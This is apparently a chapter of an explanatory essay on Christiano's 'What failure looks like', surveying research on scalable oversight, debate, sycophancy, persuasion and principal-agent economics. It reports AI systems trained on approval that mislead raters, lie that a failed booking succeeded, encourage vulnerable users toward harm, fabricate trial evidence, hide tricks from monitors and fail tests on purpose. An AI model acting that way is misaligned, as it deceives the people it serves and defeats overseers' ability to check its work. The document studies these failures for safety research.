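One commenter found society's competence the least plausible part of the story, and asked why it has no wars and no reckless groups building AI that doesn't even try to look good by human standards. Christiano replied that the world has gone about seventy years without a major war, which is longer than the crucial part of the story. He said that the story does include reckless groups, but that the sensors and audits don't slow everyone else down enough to give those groups much of an advantage. He also doubted that society would be so competent. He thought a messier collapse was likely, but that people would at least see the trouble coming while they could still understand it.

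### Can AI help people judge work they don't understand?

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. They usually study it by asking non-experts hard questions whose answers the researchers know, and measuring whether AI help makes the non-experts more accurate.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI got exactly three of the four right. People scored about 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the AI, less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong but not overall.

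A second study gave 106 freelancers much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answer online. Half received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while a separate group of ten people with no AI help scored 73%. After doing their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The two best people in the group without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone with AI help, although a group of ten is too small to conclude much from.

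Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the AI for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people using their own answer when they knew it and trusting the AI when they didn't. This works only as long as people know things that the AI doesn't.

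Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a clearer benefit in asking people to judge only the cases where the AI was unsure. The task was to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from them.

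Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes AI assistance for human raters but warns that they might always defer to a persuasive explanation. As raters gained practice, the search results and passages stopped helping, and the assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. People made the final decision on only about 15% of the sentences, and a better fact-checker would probably leave them fewer.

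Debate has produced some of the more encouraging results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. They questioned either two AI debaters over three rounds or a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar comparison on little-known developments in science and technology, in a set of experiments with 507 people. About half began with a false belief about the topic.

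| Questions | AI help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Science and technology | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Science and technology | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser can talk people out of a correct answer. In the COVID-19 experiment, when people began with the right answer and then met an adviser who argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Debate gives people some protection, because someone is always arguing for the truth.

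But 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3% in the same experiments. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time on similar questions, with no debate to read. The comparison is a little unfair to the human judges, because Carro and colleagues deliberately included so many with false beliefs. Still, anyone who wanted accurate answers would be tempted to let an AI do the judging, which is how people in Christiano's story lose track of what their own auditors are doing.

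AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate either. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma 3, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Evidence on using debate to train AI is also mixed. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced reward hacking compared with training on an AI's ratings. In a separate experiment on mathematics, debate training raised accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

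All this help has to keep working as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of oversight as games between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger AI improved. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are too complicated to follow. It proposes that AI systems work through their disagreements together, so that reaching the truth doesn't depend on a human catching the mistake. That might well produce better answers, but people who couldn't follow the discussion would again have to judge the process by its results.

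## How optimising for approval produces manipulation

Judging AI by its results means relying on somebody to report them, often the person the work was for. That might be a customer who buys again, a resident who doesn't complain, or a voter who feels that life has improved. *What failure looks like* describes how four institutions that depend on such judgements could end up deceiving the people they serve. Each can raise its measure by changing what those people believe, as well as by improving what they receive.

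### Four institutions

Christiano expects companies to deliver value to consumers "as measured by profit". Profit tracks value fairly well while customers can tell a good product from a bad one and take their money elsewhere. Suppose an AI system runs a company's prices, adverts and customer service, trying thousands of small changes and keeping the profitable ones. Some of these changes improve the product, while others hide a fee or make a subscription slightly harder to cancel. Real improvements tend to cost more as the product gets better, but exploiting customers' inattention stays cheap. Christiano thinks profit would eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. The police would normally notice extortion and theft, but in the essay they are failing at the same time.

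Investors own shares in these companies, and some of them want to use the profits to change the world. One might pay to restore a wetland and hire advisers to oversee the work. She can't inspect it herself, so she keeps the advisers whose reports convince her that the money is doing good. Writing a convincing report is easier than restoring a wetland, which is slow and may not work, so she ends up with advisers who manipulate her into thinking she has had an impact. An investor can therefore be rich on paper but have little control over anything.

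The police in the essay try to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. This could go wrong without anyone ordering it. Suppose a police force lets software test different versions of its online complaint form. One version takes twenty minutes and asks for the officer's badge number, and complaints fall by a third. The software keeps that version, and the chart looks the same as if officers had started behaving better. Christiano lists much more extreme methods, such as hiding information about police failures, creating a false sense of security, and coercing citizens.

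Legislatures pass laws that seem to address real problems and help constituents. Eventually they create this appearance by weakening people's ability to perceive problems and by telling increasingly convincing stories about where the world is going. This may be the most damaging of the four failures, because people need legislation to repair the other three. For example, nobody will ban the twenty-minute complaint form unless enough people know that it exists and understand what it does.

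Christiano's argument depends on deception becoming easier more quickly than real improvement does, at least for goals that are hard to measure. It isn't enough that deception is possible, because deceiving people takes effort and risks punishment, and AI also makes many real improvements easier. Christiano gave no data in 2019 to show that this condition holds, but researchers have since run experiments that bear on it.

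### Training on people's ratings

Two experiments from 2024, now old for this field, tested whether training for approval makes AI models misleading. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the standard method of training on human ratings. Their models had about 7 billion parameters each and either answered questions about long passages, arguing for their answers, or wrote short programs. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct. They gave 35 paid readers three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

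After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more correct. The human judges' error rate also rose. On the reading questions, with a reward model built for the task, it went from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. On programs, it went from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests available. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed those tests but were still wrong. The question-answering models learned to select evidence that supported their answers, invent evidence, and make consistent arguments for wrong answers. Wen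 and colleagues also tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at finding sabotage that other researchers had deliberately planted, but here it did no better than chance.

People had only three minutes to check an argument about a passage of several thousand words, and with more time they would presumably have caught more errors. But developers' raters work under time limits too, and Christiano worries about work that people couldn't check however long they had.

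The second experiment used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which companies can collect from their users for free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model that had already been through safety training, with other AI models playing the users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, by asking whether they were sure they wanted to go to New York in this weather. Like the long complaint form, both tactics get rid of the complaint without fixing the problem.

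In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to people who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Behaviour that affects so few people is easy to miss in an average over all users, and the model did nearly as well as before on standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

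The obvious fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about the booking, but the model then tried more often to talk users out of booking, which is harder to catch. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

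Williams and colleagues invented the users and chose settings where they expected trouble. They wrote some users' backgrounds to suggest gullibility, though they report that the result doesn't depend on this. The experiment therefore can't measure how often real feedback would produce manipulation, but it does show that a model can learn manipulation even when most users don't reward it.

### Competing for an audience

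The companies and legislators in Christiano's scenario also compete with rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities each picked their favorite. The models then trained on the winning messages. In the version shown below, they also learned to predict what the audience would think of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

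| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model (points above 50%) | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

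False claims became more common in five of the six cases. Typical ones were minor, such as a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material, or a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou give most of their results as percentage increases, up to 188.6% for Qwen on social media, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. More than nine in ten messages contained no false claim that the checking model could find. Their summary also pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation, so the table keeps each model's figures together.

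The pattern isn't entirely consistent either. On social media, the simulated users chose Llama's posts slightly more often after training, although fewer of those posts contained disinformation. Qwen made more false claims about products but sold hardly any more of them. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This shows that what a model learns from a simulated audience can work on a real one, but not that the false claims were the reason.

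Later experiments found larger effects. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a game from criminal trials held at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor, and a larger one played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any claim that went beyond it as a fabrication. After three rounds, the prosecutor earned

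r = μ₃ − μ₀

where μ₀ is the juror's initial probability of convicting and μ₃ is the final one. (A small extra reward for using the right format is left out here.)

Training raised the smaller prosecutor's average gain from 0.49 to 0.86 against a stubborn juror who started out 10% likely to convict, leaving the juror almost certain to do so. The prosecutor's fabrications rose from about one per trial to more than six. It also fabricated more in two games it hadn't trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Wei and colleagues then compared 42 persuasion strategies, controlling for the strength of each case. Fabricating evidence, misrepresenting it and pressuring the juror were among those most closely associated with winning. Logical argument was too, so the reward didn't favour dishonesty as such, but it gave the prosecutor no reason to avoid it.

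As training went on, the prosecutor got worse at recognising that its own fabrications were false, so some of them seem to have been mistakes rather than lies. But when the researchers trained it to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, it still used about as many prohibited strategies as before. Listing the prohibited strategies in its instructions helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. In some cases it recognised in its written reasoning that a strategy was prohibited and used it anyway.

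Penalties worked much better. The researchers changed the reward to

r = μ₃ − μ₀ − 0.3k

where k is the number of different prohibited strategies that a monitoring model found in the prosecutor's arguments. This cut the use of such strategies by 55% to 72%. The prosecutors also became less persuasive than they would have been without penalties. Their gains grew by about 26% to 49% over training, compared with roughly 75% to 130% when only the verdict counted.

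The formula helps explain why some dishonesty remained. If inventing evidence raises the juror's belief by 0.4, the prosecutor still gains 0.1 after the penalty. Inventing a second piece of evidence adds no further penalty, because the penalty counts kinds of strategy, not individual lies. A stricter formula might fix both problems. But the researchers used the same monitoring model to set the penalty and to measure the improvement, so even with a stricter formula, a prosecutor that had learned to hide its tricks from that model would look the same as one that had stopped using them.

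Other work from 2026 supports the idea that AI agents can deceive without being told to. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived in most of their bids by default. Explicit permission made them deceive more, but they didn't win more often. In multi-round bidding, one group of models won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also found strategic deception among bargaining agents in simulations, and warned that agents trained to maximise financial returns might behave the same way in real markets.

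Training doesn't always push in this direction. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), fifty steps of reinforcement learning made no statistically clear difference to how models behaved, while fine-tuning them towards honesty reduced how often they lied. Fifty steps is short, half as long as the training in the Old Bailey game without penalties, but the result is a reminder that these effects depend on the details.

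### What persuades real people

Most of the audiences in these experiments were AI models, which may be easier to fool than people, or at least easier in different ways. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models instructed to change the person's mind. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a political statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also assessed 466,769 of the models' claims using an AI fact-checker, which they validated against professional fact-checkers.

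Several changes that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies that a reward model predicts will persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |
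| Telling Llama to make up information | −0.7, possibly chance | −2.5 |

The last row is evidence against the simple view that lies persuade better than the truth. Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people a lot of facts and evidence worked best, ahead of established techniques such as storytelling and appealing to people's moral values. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. After accounting for how many claims a model made, false claims didn't add any persuasion.

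So the falsehoods look more like a by-product. A model that makes 25 claims in a short conversation runs out of things it knows, and some of what it adds is wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This fits the mathematical model from earlier, in which an optimiser gives up whatever its proxy leaves out. The proxy here was a change of opinion, and accuracy fell because it didn't count towards that, even though nobody gained anything from the falsehoods themselves.

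That result is some comfort, because it suggests developers could demand accuracy without losing much persuasive power. It is also evidence against the claim that deception is already the easiest way to persuade people. 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But in Christiano's scenario, manipulation keeps improving through trial and error, while these researchers at most picked the best of 12 or 20 possible replies. Wei and colleagues found that honesty reduced persuasiveness more, but their audience was an AI juror.

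Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI using the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. With GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. The participants were paid, and people outside a study may not want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with an AI that is trying to change their minds.

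AI has also been becoming more persuasive relative to humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. We can therefore no longer take reassurance from the fact that people have long coped with skilled human persuaders, though people can still choose not to listen.

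Persuasive AI can also leave people better informed. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated more than 99% true. The debates described earlier also helped people give up false beliefs.

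However, the researchers had given the AI a true conclusion to argue for, so persuading people also meant informing them. Christiano's distinction between the two matters only when they differ, as they do if the AI works for someone who profits from a particular answer. One good result shows that the technology can support people's judgement, but not how often anyone will pay for it to do so.

Even perfect accuracy might not be enough. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI trying to give people what they want will find the task easier if they want simpler things. In their simulations, truthful, non-coercive AI advisers still narrowed people's choices, partly by amplifying chance differences in early recommendations. Advisers that could affect people's values directly changed them drastically, even when their influence was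 ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were very simple, so I would not rely much on the numbers.

### When people prefer advice that serves them worse

The most relevant evidence for Christiano's scenario comes from cases where people give higher ratings to something that makes their judgement worse. Training on those ratings would push AI towards worsening people's judgement, even if everyone rated honestly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in personal advice.

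Researchers first compared 11 AI models with people and found that, on average, the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

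Two experiments with 1,604 people then tested the effects of such advice. In one, people read about a dispute, imagined they were the person in the wrong, and saw a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, people talked to an AI about a conflict from their own lives.

| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
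| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason for the effect on repair.

The evidence is stronger for the imagined disputes, because other people had agreed on who was wrong. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was wrong, and some participants may have been right to stop apologising. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not what they did, after a single conversation about a fairly minor conflict. Still, a company that looked only at its ratings would conclude that the sycophantic AI was the better product.

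OpenAI came close to that mistake in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's tests had looked good, and early users seemed to like the update. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it.

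This episode supports both sides. A leading company trained on approval and got flattery, while its measures improved. It also found the fault and corrected it within days, as Christiano expects people to do for a while. The correction was quick because the flattery was so obvious that users complained and made fun of it, and subtler flattery might have remained.

A study of real conversations suggests what subtler manipulation might look like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude over one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The study looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that depended on their values. It links these effects directly to Christiano's "you get what you measure",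 in which people can no longer see the world accurately or judge it by their own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. The AI seldom invented things and more often agreed too eagerly with what users already believed, for example by confirming that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Some users had it write messages to their partners and family and sent them unchanged.

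Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of this second group gave no sign of having noticed.

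This is probably the closest match to Christiano's scenario in real data. Users rated conversations lower when they could see the harm and higher when they couldn't. This is a correlation, though, and users who want agreement may simply give higher ratings. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't follow what happened to users afterwards.

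They also tested whether a developer's own training would make disempowering replies more common. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to choose the best. Choosing more selectively made disempowering replies neither much more common nor much less. This suggests that a preference model trained to value honesty and harmlessness can avoid most of the pressure toward disempowering replies that raw user ratings would create. To make such replies less common, a developer would first need a way to score disempowerment that users themselves hadn't noticed.

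## What a more capable agent can keep for itself

Employers have always had trouble telling whether someone is working for them or only appearing to. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, where the employer is the principal and whoever does the work is the agent. The economist Robin Hanson thought the companies, police forces and advisers in Christiano's 2019 essay were all examples of this problem. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argued that the large body of research on such problems gives no reason to expect a catastrophe.

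Hanson starts from the fact that an employer must pay an agent at least enough to cover the cost of the work. If the employer can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent may earn more than that, and the extra is called an agency rent. The employer may also get less of what it wanted, even if the agent gains nothing from this. Hanson finds it plausible that both losses grow roughly in proportion to the work, so people who delegate twice as much and get twice as much out of it would also lose about twice as much, and would still be better off. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up far worse off than before.

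Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate. According to Hanson, economists have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume agents who reason perfectly, and the rents in those models are usually modest.

Hanson gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a queen, who needs people to manage her wealth or her kingdom. He thinks it is far from obvious that more capable advisers would leave her worse off, and suspects she would be better off. In his view, anyone who believes AI advisers are radically different needs to argue for it. Even if they are, he thought it was too early to work on the problem, because nobody yet knew the details of powerful AI.

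### A contract with and without faking

A made-up contract shows how both Hanson and Christiano could be right. The child hires a manager for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. Working hard costs the manager 10. The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if he works hard and 0.3 if he doesn't. The child sees only whether it succeeded, and the manager has no savings, so she can't fine him for failure. She offers him a bonus w for success and nothing otherwise. He will work hard if

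0.8w − 10 ≥ 0.3w

which means the bonus must be at least 10/0.5 = 20. His expected pay is then 0.8 × 20 = 16, which is 6 more than his effort costs him. That 6 is his agency rent. The child keeps 80 − 16 = 64 on average. If she could watch him work, she could pay him just 10 and keep 70.

More generally, let p be the probability of success with effort, q the probability of *apparent* success without it, and c the cost of effort. The rent is then

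cq / (p − q)

| Manager | p | q | Bonus needed | Rent | Child keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 64 |
| Better at the job | 0.95 | 0.3 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 80.4 |
| Better at faking success | 0.8 | 0.75 | 200 | 150 | −80 |
| Better at both | 0.95 | 0.75 | 50 | 37.5 | 47.5 |

A manager who is only better at the job earns a smaller rent and leaves the child richer, as Hanson expects. A manager who is only better at faking would need a bonus of 200 for a project worth 100, so no contract that makes him work is worth offering, which is closer to Christiano's worry. Many capable managers would presumably be better at both. The one in the table does excellent work but leaves the child with less than the original manager did, because she has to pay so much more for honest work. With p at 0.95, she ends up with less once q passes about 0.64.

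None of these outcomes is a disaster, because the child knows how good each manager is at faking and can always offer no bonus and accept a 30% chance of success. She does worse if she doesn't know and offers the usual bonus of 20 to the manager who is better at faking. He fakes, because faking brings him 15 on average and honest work would bring him only 6 after subtracting his effort. 75% of her projects appear to succeed, close to the 80% she expected, and her accounts show an average profit of 60. In fact only 30% succeed, and her real average profit is 15.

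### Rising China and the king next door

Christiano didn't think his scenario required unusually large rents. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's reply to Hanson, *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), quotes his explanation to them that rents simply make AI systems better off as a group, and so give humans a new competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People with AI would probably be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future, and a war or a race for scarce resources could leave them worse off in absolute terms as well.

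On this view, ordinary rents are enough, and the worst damage comes after the work is done. Economic models of agency measure what an agent gains from its job. If the agent spends its pay on a gun and later shoots its employer, that loss doesn't count as a rent. Carlier and Davidson therefore concluded that the economics neither conflicts with Christiano's scenario nor supports its later stages. They also thought Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable, since Christiano had written that people would be getting richer "for a while" and that proxies would stop tracking what they stood for.

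In his reply to Hanson, Christiano changed the story of the child. He said she becomes worse off when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. Competition between the kingdoms then becomes too complicated for her to follow, so she has to rely more on her own advisers and gives up more and more influence to them. He also argued that a gap in intelligence works like a gap in information, since an adviser may know things that the child could work out in principle but not in practice.

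Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause agency problems, such as information about an agent's ability and effort, and that smarter agents don't obviously have much more such information. He asked for concrete models in which a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems, or in which two rivals both lose when the pool of advisers they hire from gets smarter. The request was fair, because Christiano's neighbouring king is only a story. But the ability to fake success is a hidden ability, and it seems likely to grow with intelligence.

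### How well the economics transfers

Hanson said some existing models already had perfectly rational agents and less rational principals, and that they didn't show huge extra rents. Carlier and Davidson searched for such models and asked several contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a company exploiting its customers' mistakes.

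They also found the models brittle. Each describes a very specific arrangement, and small changes in its assumptions can completely change the best contract, so there is probably no general answer to how large AI's rents would be. Daniel Garrett, one of the economists they consulted, pointed out that it is easy to write a model in which an employer rewards some outcome without realising that the agent can achieve it by a method that kills everyone. He suggested that economists give little attention to such models because the conclusion is so immediate, and said that nobody should take the research to mean that such incentives can't occur.

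Hanson objected that people could call any theory brittle or limited, and that simple models such as supply and demand are still useful. He thought that if an employer's ignorance matters so much, someone should add a model of it to the research. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against high rents, and said his claim was about who has the burden of proof.

Competition might keep rents low, because copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. Wei Dai asked why competing agents wouldn't bid away their rents altogether. In the contract above, they can't do this by accepting a smaller bonus, because a bonus of 15 would no longer give the manager a reason to work hard. They could pay the child 6 in advance for the job, but a manager without savings couldn't do that, and neither could an AI with no money of its own.

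An AI might not be able to keep a rent. Carlier and Davidson suggest that it might take the rent as extra computing power, but some systems are switched off after a task and can't save anything. Hanson told them that an AI's owners might take most of the wealth it generates, as slave owners took most of what slaves earned beyond subsistence. He defined agency rents as what the AI could keep above subsistence.

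### Advisers who depose rulers

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, looked for historical cases like Hanson's young queen. Edward V of England became king at twelve. His protector soon deposed him, probably had him killed, and took the throne as Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists seldom examine such cases because they study settings where institutions are strong enough to punish the worst betrayals. One textbook that Carlier and Davidson quote assumes that courts enforce every legal contract perfectly. If AI systems grew too powerful for courts and police to restrain, most of the economics would no longer apply.

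Armstrong added that advisers have deposed many grown emperors, kings and tsars too. One reader replied that a list of only rulers who fell is a biased sample, and that the relevant question is whether children lose their thrones more often than adults. If they don't, that is some evidence that a wider gap in ability doesn't make betrayal more likely. The examples show that an agent can gain far more than a generous bonus, which is enough to counter a claim that agency losses are always modest, but they don't show that the gap in ability caused the betrayals.

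Carlier and Davidson were less worried about enforcement, because they thought people would quickly notice if they couldn't hold AI to its contracts, and would stop using it. A commenter doubted this, because people in Christiano's scenario are getting richer and are mostly happy with the results, so they might accept some losses and keep using AI.

### AI agents in newer economic models

In some recent research, the agent is the company that sells the AI. A customer who pays for computation can't easily tell how much of it the job needed, or which model did the work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) works out the best contract when the company secretly chooses both the model and the amount of computation. That contract pays the company a fixed share of the value it produces. In simulations based on six pairs of open models, a customer and a company that learned by trial and error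 settled close to that contract.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that the problem disappears if the buyer can afford an inspection that reveals which model the seller used. Better tests generally reduced the seller's gains. In one experiment, though, they benefited the seller as well as the buyer, because the best model was worth paying for only when the buyer could check that the seller had used it. Both results support Hanson, at least for work that people can check.

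Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that most people dislike work, while developers may be able to design AI that doesn't. If so, c in the contract above is zero, and so is the rent. But they compare an AI's training reward to an incomplete contract, which can't cover every situation, so nobody can be sure what the AI is optimising. In that case, c stands for whatever else the AI would rather do with its computing power. They add that courts can't yet deal with AI agents as they do with companies. An AI agent has no legal identity, and suing one would be useful only if it had assets that a court could seize.

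*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the more basic point that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent can act on it. A human manager understands a bonus, but an AI that ignores its pay may do excellent or terrible work, and changing the contract won't affect the quality of that work.

If AI agents do respond to rewards, greater capability can help or hurt. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a designer who doesn't know how capable an AI is or how far its goals differ from hers. She uses tests to decide which actions to allow, but an AI can fail them on purpose to seem less capable than it is, though it can't seem more capable. In a simple version of the problem, if more capable AI tends to have better goals, she does as well as if she had known the AI's capability and goals from the start. If more capable AI tends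 to have worse goals, testing is useless, and the best she can do is give every AI the same permissions. Hanson's clause "all else equal" leaves out this link between capability and goals.

Bergemann and colleagues also find, more hopefully, that a weak AI monitor can in principle choose rewards that lead a stronger AI to take the action people want, even if both AIs have the wrong goals and the designer doesn't know how wrong. This requires the right menu of rewards and AI systems that respond to those rewards exactly as they do in the model.

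### Models in which everyone loses

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) comes close to the model Hanson asked for, in which competing employers all lose. It describes an economy in which machines produce both consumer goods and more machines, and each machine's software determines how much of its output goes into new machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines that make too many copies of themselves sell for less and die out. But if buyers' information about what a machine does is even slightly noisy, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

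Very small faults are hard to spot and slightly useful to the machine that has them. A fault half as large helps the machine spread about half as much, but the market's power to hold the machine back falls by more than half. So some fault is always small enough to spread, and then a slightly worse one can follow.

In the model, competition between well-informed, profit-seeking firms isn't enough to protect people when inspection is slightly imperfect. We can learn little about intelligence from this result, because the machines aren't smarter than their owners and get their advantage from copying themselves. The model also leaves out the possibility that the owners would notice they had less to eat and pass a law in response.

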